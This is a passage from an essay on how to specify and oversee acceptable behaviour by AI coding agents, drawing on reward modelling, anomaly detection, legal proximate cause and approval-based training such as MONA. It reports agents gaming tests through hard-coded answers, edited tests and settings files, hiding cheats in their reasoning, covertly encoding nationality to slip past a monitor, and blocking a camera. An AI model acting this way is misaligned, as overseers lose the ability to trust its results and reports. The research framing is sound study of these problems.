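5. After many comparisons, the agent trains to get high scores from the reward model, so nobody has to look at each new attempt.

The formula comes from a paper that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

> P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and e is a constant of about 2.72. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. If 80 out of 100 people prefer an honest repair to hard-coded answers, a lead of about 1.4 for the honest repair fits their choices best.

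If judges split evenly between two attempts, the reward model fits their choices best by giving both attempts the same score. The scores would also be equal if every judge were indifferent, so they can't show that half of the judges strongly object to one of the attempts.

A comparison also leaves out the reason for the choice. Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, suggests that preference training reduces very different complaints, such as that an answer was false or badly formatted, to one number. Parris offers this as an untested hypothesis about why models hide their uncertainty, but using a single score matters for route constraints whether or not the hypothesis is right. Suppose a reward model has learned to add 3 points for not cheating, 2 for a clear explanation and 2 for speed. A quick, well-explained cheat scores 4, and a slow,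 honest repair with a muddled explanation scores 3. The prohibition the engineer wanted has become a preference that other qualities can outweigh.

Still, people can use comparisons to teach things that nobody knows how to define. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The judges compared short video clips, so they could see how the robot got from one position to another.

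### What the judge has to see

If the engineer compares runs by their test results alone, a genuine repair, hard-coded answers and an edited test all look the same, so she can only guess. Showing her the whole run wouldn't help if the reward model still received only the results. The model would give runs with the same results the same score, so the formula would predict a 50% chance that she prefers either one, whatever she chose.

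The table shows which records allow a judge to tell an honest repair from three other runs.

| What the judge sees | Hard-coded answers | A test edited and left that way | A test edited and restored before an honest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | No | No | No |
| Final files | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full record of actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Examples selected by their results can teach the wrong routes. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models against a testing program with known weaknesses, and the models learned to exploit them. One trick was to add a settings file that made failed tests count as passed. The researchers then gave other models some of the programs the small models had written as references for different tasks, choosing them only because they had passed.

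Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 51.5% of its own programs when given three such references, and in 84.9% when given ten. Claude Opus 5 stayed between 15% and 18%, and GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. GPT-5.5 could surely have copied the trick, so its training had probably given it some standard that the examples didn't override.

A full record has to include the agent's actions as well as its own account of them. Hu and colleagues used another model to check the reasoning behind the small models' cheats. Judged by this check, the reasoning hid or disguised the cheat about 30% of the time for two of the models and nearly always for the other two.

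### Inferring prohibitions from demonstrations

The engineer may have no verdicts but plenty of records of colleagues repairing programs. An algorithm can use these to work out what the colleagues were avoiding. Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry published a method of this kind in 2019. It assumes that people tend to take routes with higher rewards, except where some unknown constraint rules them out:

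> P(route) = e^R(route) / (the sum of e^R over all permitted routes)

where R is the reward of a route. Suppose that a colleague could pass the tests by repairing the program, hard-coding the answers or editing the tests, and that all three have the same reward. With nothing forbidden, each has a probability of 1/3. If 20 colleagues all repaired the program, the probability of that record is (1/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3.5 billion. A ban on editing tests leaves two routes and raises the probability to about 1 in a million. A further ban on hard-coding raises it to 1. The algorithm adds the prohibitions that do most to make the record probable, and stops when another would make little difference.

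If the shortcuts are quicker than the repair, and so have a higher reward, their absence from the record is even stronger evidence of a prohibition. But the method provides little evidence about routes that nobody was tempted to take. The colleagues also never rewrote the testing program. If that would have taken them all day, they were unlikely to do it anyway, so assuming a ban hardly changes the probability of the record. An agent that can rewrite the program in seconds would then learn almost nothing from the record about whether it is allowed to.

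### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose each of the 20 colleagues changed exactly one file, and none of those files was a test. Their records fit the rule "never edit a test", but also "never edit more than one file" and "never edit a file whose name begins with 'test'". We can tell which rule the agent has learned only when it meets a case where the rules differ, such as a test file with an unusual name. The same problem arises with Wittgenstein's pupil, who continued the series correctly up to 1000 and then wrote 1004.

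Researchers who study human judgment face this problem too. Quillien compared three possible explanations of when people call a lucky success intentional: the agent's desire caused it, the agent knew how to bring it about, or the agent's action made it more probable. Across twelve versions of the stories, average ratings of all three correlated with average ratings of intention, at 0.98, 0.82 and 0.88 respectively.

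Quillien tested the explanations with a case in which their predictions differ. Liz wants a green gumball and presses the button that usually delivers one. The machine draws from the wrong container, but she still gets a green gumball. The mix-up lowered ratings of intention more if Liz knew what the buttons did than if she had pressed one at random. Ratings of causation followed the same pattern, but ratings of know-how and probability did not.

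The engineer can also look for examples where rival rules give different results, such as a run in which an agent rightly corrects a faulty test. But she has to think of the rival rules first, and she had trouble with written constraints because she couldn't think of everything.

In practice, a learner doesn't treat every rule that fits the examples as equally likely. Quillien and German thought it would be very hard to teach the concept of intention to a machine that started as a blank slate, because children build it from abilities they already have to reason about minds and causes. Language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about software and cheating, so they are more likely to learn "never edit a test" than a rule about file names. But if a model has different habits of judgment from ours, its judgments may match ours on every example and still differ later. For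 instance, judging people by results and judging them by effort give the same answers whenever the people who try hardest also achieve most.

### Training against a learned judge

A reward model can agree with people about nearly every run and still be a bad target for training. The agent makes so many attempts that the model is likely to score some bad ones highly, and training then makes those more common. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between an object and the camera, which made it look to the judges as if it had grasped the object.

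In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the problem in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate it. As they selected answers more strongly by a small model's scores, those scores kept rising, but the large model's scores for the same answers rose and then fell. Hu and colleagues cite a finding by Wen and colleagues (2025) that training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing but did not make answers correct more often.

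Hu and colleagues used a fixed testing program instead of a learned judge, but their experiments show how far a score can diverge from what it is meant to measure. In one set of experiments, the instructions described three ways of tricking the tests, with wording that ranged from requesting their use to prohibiting it. As training went on, more and more programs passed the tests, but the share that also passed a stricter check stayed near zero. The prohibitions delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

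When Hu and colleagues had a separate model review the code, fewer cheats got through, but the reviewers also rejected some honest solutions. A one-sided rule does this too, and the engineer may accept it. She should worry more about training an agent to satisfy the reviewer, because the agent would then get rewards for whatever the reviewer overlooks. Models may also make cheats more persuasive without such training. When one model repeatedly used programs from the previous round as references, it justified one of the tricks more often and more convincingly.

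### Where the specification goes

A trained reward model is a finite list of numbers, and if it is fixed before the agent starts acting, it is itself a specification. Learning is therefore one way to produce a finite statement of the acceptable routes, so it does not avoid step 2.

A defender of the argument could reply that step 2 concerns only statements that people can write and understand. This version is more plausible, since nobody wrote down what makes a good backflip. But the philosophers' failures give it little support, because the philosophers were looking for conditions that hold in every possible case, and nobody would expect the backflip model to meet that standard.

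Learning also requires people to decide a good deal in advance. The engineer chooses the tasks, the judges, the question they answer and what they see. If she shows them only the final files, her reward model will not penalize an agent that edits the tests and then restores them, and a written rule with the same gap wouldn't either. The gap may be harder to find in the reward model, because she can read a written rule and notice a missing clause, but she mostly has to check a reward model by trying it on cases she has thought of.

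She could keep collecting verdicts and retraining the model. This would correct the model for each surprising case only after somebody had noticed it, and between updates the model would be as fixed as a written rule.

### Pointing to the normal mechanism

Another proposal is to check whether a good-looking result came about inside the model in the usual way. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, proposed this in 2022 under the name *mechanistic anomaly detection*. For the coding agent it might work as follows:

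1. The engineer collects runs in which the tests passed and she has confirmed that the program was right.
2. Researchers study the model's internal activity in these trusted runs to find what normally leads it to predict that the tests will pass.
3. When a new run looks successful, a detector checks whether the same internal process accounts for the prediction.
4. If something else accounts for it, the detector flags the run, even if nobody knows what went wrong.

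This resembles Goldman's deferral to neuroscience, because both rely on examples of normal cases instead of a definition of what makes them normal. Keil objected to Goldman that somebody has to sort the cases first. The engineer does have to do some sorting, but only to identify good cases. A detector can then flag a cramp, a sneeze or an attack of nerves as different from an ordinary decision, even if the three have nothing in common.

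This method gives the engineer false alarms. A brilliant repair that works differently from any in her collection may trigger the detector, as AlphaGo's famous move might have done. A routine repair in an unfamiliar programming language also produces unusual internal activity, so somebody has to say which differences matter.

The method has another blind spot, which recalls what Keil said about the wild pigs. If the agent makes a genuine but useless repair that happens to crash the testing program, and the program reports success, there may be nothing unusual inside the agent, because it predicted that the tests would pass for the ordinary reason. The detector can flag a strange route only if the model it examines predicted that route.

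Practical detectors mostly rely on fairly crude measures, such as how far the internal activity in a new run is from that in trusted runs. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested many detectors on models trained to answer correctly in some contexts and make systematic errors in others. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers thought the method might be useful where little is at stake, but that higher-stakes uses would need better detectors and better ways of testing them.

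## Judging routes one case at a time

Courts have to deal with deviant causal chains whether or not anyone can define them. If a man shoots at somebody and misses, but the shot leads to the victim's death in some other way, a jury may have to decide whether he is guilty of murder. Step 4 of the reconstruction offers this kind of judgment as an alternative to a written specification, and the courts' experience with it gives engineers some idea of what to expect.

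### The falling piano

Criminal courts usually apply two tests before they hold someone responsible for a result. Under the *but-for test*, the result must not have happened without what the defendant did. Under the test of *proximate cause*, the connection must also be close enough for the defendant to answer for the result.

Robinson (2015), in *The Model Penal Code's Conceptual Error on the Nature of Proximate Cause*, gives the classic example. A man shoots at someone and misses. The victim runs away, and twenty blocks later a piano being hoisted to a high window falls and kills him. He would not have been under the piano if the man had not shot at him, so the case passes the first test but fails the second. Robinson reports general agreement that the gunman is guilty of attempted murder but not of murder.

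The but-for test by itself excludes some cases that look like deviant causation. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, describes a son who poisoned his mother's glass of milk. She drank some, but died of an unrelated heart attack before the poison could work. The son wanted her dead and acted on that wish, and she died, but he didn't cause her death, so there was no deviant causal chain.

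Some rulings on proximate cause depend mostly on medical facts. In one English case, a man stabbed another with a bayonet. The victim's helpers dropped him twice on the way to the medical station, where he received the wrong treatment and died. The attacker was nevertheless guilty of murder, because the wound was still bleeding when the victim died. In another case, the stab wound had largely healed when the hospital gave the victim a drug despite his known intolerance to it, and the treatment killed him. Simester thinks a forensic scientist could distinguish the two cases without making a moral judgment. But he thinks proximate cause depends partly on norms where separate chains of events cross, as when a falling piano hits a fleeing man.

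### "Too remote or accidental"

The best-known attempt to put the second test into words is section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for states to adapt. Its drafters found that courts had developed varying and sometimes inconsistent rules, and they wrote a general standard instead of systematising them. A result does not count against a defendant if it is "too remote or accidental in its occurrence" to have a just bearing on his liability or on the gravity of his offence.

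The drafters wrote this to tell juries which question to answer, not to analyze proximate cause. Robinson considers it an improvement on the older fixed rules, which were complicated, still incomplete, and often at odds with people's sense of justice. It would fail as an analysis because it comes close to saying that a person is not liable when the connection is too weak for liability. Simester quotes a similar worry about legal causation in general, that holding someone liable *because* he caused an injury becomes a tautology if "caused" already means that he should be liable.

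They had more trouble deciding what the question was about. They attached the clause to the defendant's state of mind, so it applies only when the actual result was not within his purpose or contemplation. Bennett's gunman wanted the man to die, and the man died. If "result" just means the death, a jury never considers whether the pigs made the death too accidental.

If "result" includes the manner of death, then almost every killing departs from the killer's purpose. Robinson imagines a shooter with some medical background who aims at the heart to stop it. The bullet punctures a lung instead, and the victim drowns in his own blood. Nobody thinks the shooter should escape a murder conviction, but the jury would first have to decide whether the intended death and the actual one are the "same kind of injury or harm". Robinson would move the clause so that it concerns the link between conduct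 and result, whatever the defendant had in mind. Most states have rejected the section, and he reports that it has caused confusion in the few that adopted it.

Philosophers are similarly divided over whether the conditions should concern the agent's plan or the causal connection. So even if a jury decides each case, someone must first write the question it answers, and a badly written question can lead the jury to consider the wrong issue.

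Some states have added to the clause. New Jersey's version, in Justia's *Causal relationship between conduct and result*, also requires that the result not be too "dependent on another's volitional act". That would help with Bernstein's case in which an assassin misses, but the noise wakes a second assassin, who shoots the same victim. The victim dies of a gunshot, much as the first assassin planned. Hawaii treats natural events and other people's choices in separate provisions for clarity, according to a commentary published by its legislature. These additions are small rules within a standard, and they cover a kind of case that legislators could foresee.

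### Rulings on unforeseeable routes

The usual test of proximate cause is whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm. Bernstein describes this as a constraint in tort law, under which people sue for compensation, but not in criminal law. *Legal Causation* (2015), from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, gives it as the test in criminal law too.

Bernstein mainly complains that the law leaves deviant causation underspecified, because legal definitions do not settle how closely the actual route or manner of death must resemble what the defendant planned. Bernstein thinks a gunman whose stray shot starts a fatal stampede should be guilty only of an attempt. Yet the gunman intended to kill and acted on that intention, and his act was a but-for cause of the death, so he seems to satisfy the definition of the completed crime. Bernstein overstates the problem, since the piano case shows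 that a jury can use proximate cause to reach the lesser verdict. But Bernstein is right that the jury has no standard for deciding how remote is too remote.

The results are hard to predict. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a driver going far too fast reversed his railway engine, shut it off and jumped clear to try to avoid a collision. The collision happened anyway and did not hurt Bunting at first, but it restarted the engine, which then struck and injured him. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled for Bunting, although nobody could have foreseen the route. The plaintiff in *Sundquist v. Madison Railways* also won. A streetcar accident had left her physically unharmed but traumatised. Months later the sound of a streetcar bell frightened her so much that she tripped and fell, and the fall left her paralysed.

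Bernstein calls such rulings unusual, and a Mississippi case from 1942 went the other way. An oil company negligently started a fire, and a woman who operated a bakery across the street picked up her child and ran. She tripped over a chair and had a miscarriage. The court held that the company could not have foreseen a chair inside a building when she had not noticed it at her own feet. Perhaps this ruling can be reconciled with *Sundquist*, but a lawyer advising either woman beforehand would have had little basis for predicting the outcome.

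Judges also reach different conclusions from the same facts. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, railway staff were helping a passenger onto a moving train when he dropped a parcel wrapped in newspaper. It contained fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf on the platform. She won $6,000, but New York's highest court overturned the award in 1928 by four votes to three. The majority started from the parcel, which had looked harmless, while the dissenters started from the explosion and thought it obvious that it would injure somebody standing so close. Whether a harm is foreseeable evidently depends on where one starts, much as the reliability of Shepherd's pathways depended on how one described the stampede.

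Bernstein gives two reasons against simply leaving the law flexible. Many cases settle before they reach a jury, so the parties need guidance that doesn't depend on a verdict. Judgments about causes are also easy to sway, so leaving them to individual judges increases the chance of error and bias. Both reasons also apply to AI agents, most of whose steps will never come before a judge.

### When a rule is worth writing

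Whether to write a rule depends partly on cost. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. A rule, such as a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, has its content before anyone acts. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", gets much of its content later, when a court applies it to what somebody did. Rules typically cost more to create than standards but less to apply.

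Suppose the engineer's company would need 500 hours to write detailed rules on what its coding agents may change, and 0.1 hours to check a case against them. Judging a case afresh takes an hour. For *n* cases, the costs in hours are

> with rules: 500 + 0.1*n*
>
> without rules: *n*

The two are equal when 0.9*n* = 500, so the rules break even after about 556 cases. If the agents raise a total of 50 questions a day, that takes less than two weeks.

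If the rules leave one case in five needing an hour of judgment after the check, the average time per case rises from 0.1 hours to 0.3, and the break-even point moves to about 715 cases. So it can be worth writing rules that are known to be incomplete if there are many similar cases. If each case is unlike the last, most of the 500 hours spent on the rules are wasted.

This calculation leaves out the harm done by mistakes. It also leaves out Kaplow's point that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires, whereas under a standard they have to guess what a court will say. A coding agent that must guess what the engineer would think of an edit is in the same position. None of this depends on whether non-deviance has an analysis. Even with a perfect definition of acceptable means, the company could still prefer to judge rare cases individually,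 because working out what the definition implies for each of them might take longer.

### The unwritten part of a contract

Economists and lawyers have studied a closely related problem for decades. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's reward function with a contract between a principal and a human worker. A *complete contingent contract* would fix the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. People can rarely write one, because they cannot imagine every situation, drafting takes time and money, and some things are impossible to prove to a court. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if there is a hurricane or the peas are rotten.

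Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers will routinely misspecify rewards, and that this is largely unavoidable. That is close to step 3, but they argue for it from designers' limited imagination and budgets, without relying on steps 1 and 2. So even someone who rejects the whole inference from the philosophers' failures should not expect to write a complete objective for an agent with a wide range of tasks.

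Incomplete contracts nevertheless work fairly well. In one example, a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room and is rewarded only for carrying boxes. When a vase appears in its path, it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes walks around the vase. Her contract has an implied term about breakages, which she can work out from customs and laws. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job, or feel ashamed.

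Sometimes the parties to a contract leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more, or expect a court with better information to fill it. They are choosing case-by-case judgment, but as a supplement to the written contract.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing down the customs is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because customs vary so much with the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase. But if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods, they may care very much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead want an AI system that can consult the norms of the people around it, as the worker does.

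In 2018 that was a long way off. Language models can now usually say whether to walk round the vase and why the medical equipment makes a difference. But the worker also has reasons to act on her answer. The coding agents edited tests after being told not to, so a model can be given the relevant norm and still disregard it.

### Approving a plan before the agent acts

The engineer could act as the court herself and ask the coding agent for a plan before it changes anything. This turns Lumer's question, whether someone would have gone ahead had they known about a complication, into a real question with a real answer. Suppose the agent submits the following plan:

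1. Find the tax calculation and correct it.
2. Run the tests.
3. If a test still fails, update it to match the program.

The engineer can see what is wrong with item 3 without a definition of acceptable means. She also didn't have to anticipate it, because the agent proposed it. In this respect, approval is better than any list of prohibitions she could write.

It works less well if item 3 reads "resolve any remaining failures". The agent could satisfy that item with an honest second repair, a hard-coded answer or an edited test. She can send the plan back for more detail, but the agent may not know yet which failures will remain. Plans leave some details open, whoever reads them. If she demands a new plan every time one of those details has to be settled, she ends up approving individual actions. With 200 actions a day at two minutes each, that would take her six hours and forty minutes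 a day.

She could share the work with a colleague, but two reviewers will not always agree. If each independently approves 70% of borderline plans, they will disagree on 42% of them (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). An agent that can choose its reviewer, or resubmit a plan to another one, can exploit these disagreements. Some of them will also have little to do with the plan, because disapproval strongly affects what people say about causes and intentions.

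Courts reduce this problem with appeals and precedent. Once a higher court has ruled on a kind of case, lower courts follow the ruling, and lawyers can cite it to their clients. The engineer could likewise record her verdicts and the reasons for them. Once she has rejected many edits to tests, she may as well write a rule against them. Judging single cases therefore tends to produce rules for the kinds of case that recur, leaving only new kinds to be judged individually.

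### Approval as a training signal

An overseer's approval can also shape an agent during training, before anyone puts it to work. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of learning from the total reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns from the current step alone, and an overseer supplies the foresight:

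> ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps
>
> MONA: reward for this step + overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later

The purpose is to prevent strategies that need several steps, none of which looks bad alone. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. Imagine the coding agent testing its tax program only with a price of 0. The tests would be correct, and a program that always returned 0 would pass them. With invented numbers, the rewards might look like this:

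| Tests | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ordinary training pushes the agent towards trivial tests because it counts the total reward. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests, which are equal, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the trivial ones. In the experiment, models under ordinary training learned to write overly simple tests. They earned higher measured rewards than the MONA models, but their programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. The overseer had the same limited information in both cases and never had to detect the trick.

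A second experiment used invented loan applications. The model had to summarise an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then use the summary to accept or reject it. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. Under MONA, changing the applicant's nationality made no real difference to the decisions.

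The researchers then let a fixed copy of the decision-maker finish the task and used the result as the approval, instead of asking a model whether a summary looked good. The hidden signals came back, because the agent again earned approval for whatever led to good results, including a route that the overseer did not understand. So a judge who sees the outcome can be worse for training than one who has to predict it, despite having more information.

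Approval does not have to be very accurate. In a third experiment, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one block into a hole, monitored by a camera. It could collect the reward twice by first pushing the other block in front of the camera. The more future steps the training took into account, the more likely the agent was to learn this trick. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task, but even with a lot of noise, it could look far enough ahead to succeed without learning to block the camera. This is mildly reassuring about inconsistent judges, but only if their errors are random and they don't always overlook the same trick.

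MONA does not protect against a bad route that fits into a single step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their programming agent could still hard-code the expected answers when it writes the program. The agent also has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a step is better than it is. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but the overseer then has more of them to judge.

MONA also excludes some good routes along with the bad, as a one-sided rule does, when the overseer lacks the insight to recognize the good ones. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's famous move would have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn this way, because no human expert would have approved it. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. Although the overseer judges step by step, training still ends in a specification, as it does with a reward model.

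### Asking before irreversible steps

An engineer who cannot review 200 actions a day might manage five, which would take ten minutes at two minutes each. She could let the agent work freely when she can undo what it does, and require it to ask before doing anything she can't undo, such as emailing customers or deleting the only copy of a file.

This arrangement depends on a rule for when the agent should ask. "Irreversible" is easier to define than "acceptable", and the engineer can have the agent ask whenever it is unsure. But the agent still has to predict consequences. If it deletes a folder believing that last night's backup is intact, and the backup failed, it has taken an irreversible step without knowing it.

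An AI system may also choose what to ask about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether a system's willingness to seek human input could be a sign that it shares its principal's goals, since a system has more to lose by asking when the principal would overrule its preferred action. They warn that counting requests would not be enough, because a system could ask often about matters on which it expects agreement and go ahead without asking on the others. They suggest that a better test would be based on which actions the system asks about. This requires somebody to check some of the actions it did not ask about as well.

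### Prohibitions and judgment in developers' documents

AI developers cannot supervise every user's agent, so the model itself has to do much of the judging. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its general-access Claude models, and Anthropic uses it to train them. The document combines a few fixed prohibitions, or "hard constraints", with a much longer account of what the model should weigh in other cases.

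Explaining the approach in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that specific rules "can make models’ actions more predictable, transparent, and testable", and that it uses them for some especially high-stakes behaviours. It objected to relying on them more widely because they can work badly in unanticipated situations or when a model follows them too rigidly. The constitution compares Claude with senior professionals, whom Anthropic says we trust to use their experience "rather than following rigid checklists". The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly combine rules that no user can override with defaults that users can change.

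Anthropic gives the same reasons that contract lawyers ordinarily give. Drafters fail to anticipate some situations, and applying rules rigidly in those situations produces bad results. These reasons don't depend on the claim that acceptable conduct has no definition, and the hard constraints would make little sense if nobody could ever state an unacceptable route in advance.

Having the model judge each case itself solves the problem of volume, because the judge is present at every step and costs almost nothing. But the model is then judging its own conduct, which no court would allow a party to do. The approach also depends on training having worked, and Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect its constitution. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany complains that the constitution gives little context on how the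 company incorporates it into training, which makes it difficult for outsiders to judge how much of the text ends up in the model.

### Too early or too late

A judge who rules before the agent acts can assess only the route they predict. Suppose the engineer approves a plan to repair the tax calculation, and the agent then succeeds only because its useless repair crashes the testing program. The plan and her approval were both reasonable. A more careful reviewer would probably have approved it too, just as an accomplice who checked the gunman's plan would have had no reason to ask whether the shot might stampede wild pigs.

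A judge who rules afterwards can see the whole route if somebody kept a record. If Keil is right that people specify the deviant routes only in retrospect, this is also when the principal can best say what she would have ruled out. But by then the program may have gone live and left the tax off ten thousand sales, and her verdict that she didn't mean this won't recover the tax from the customers.

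Courts accept this delay because they can order compensation afterwards, and because the prospect of a lawsuit or a prison sentence deters people beforehand. A coding agent has no money to pay compensation, and a later penalty will change what it does now only if it expects the penalty and cares about it. A court can make the company pay instead, which gives the company a reason to supervise its agents, but the company must still work out how.

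For software, the engineer can often avoid choosing between the two. She can let the agent work on a copy of the project, read the full record of what it did, and only then apply the changes to the real one. This lets her judge the route the agent actually took, and rejecting it wastes only the agent's time. She should be careful about using those verdicts to train the agent, because approval that depended on results brought the hidden signals back in the loan experiment. The copy will also lack some features of the real system, such as customers. She can't test an email this way, because the person who will read it can't be copied.
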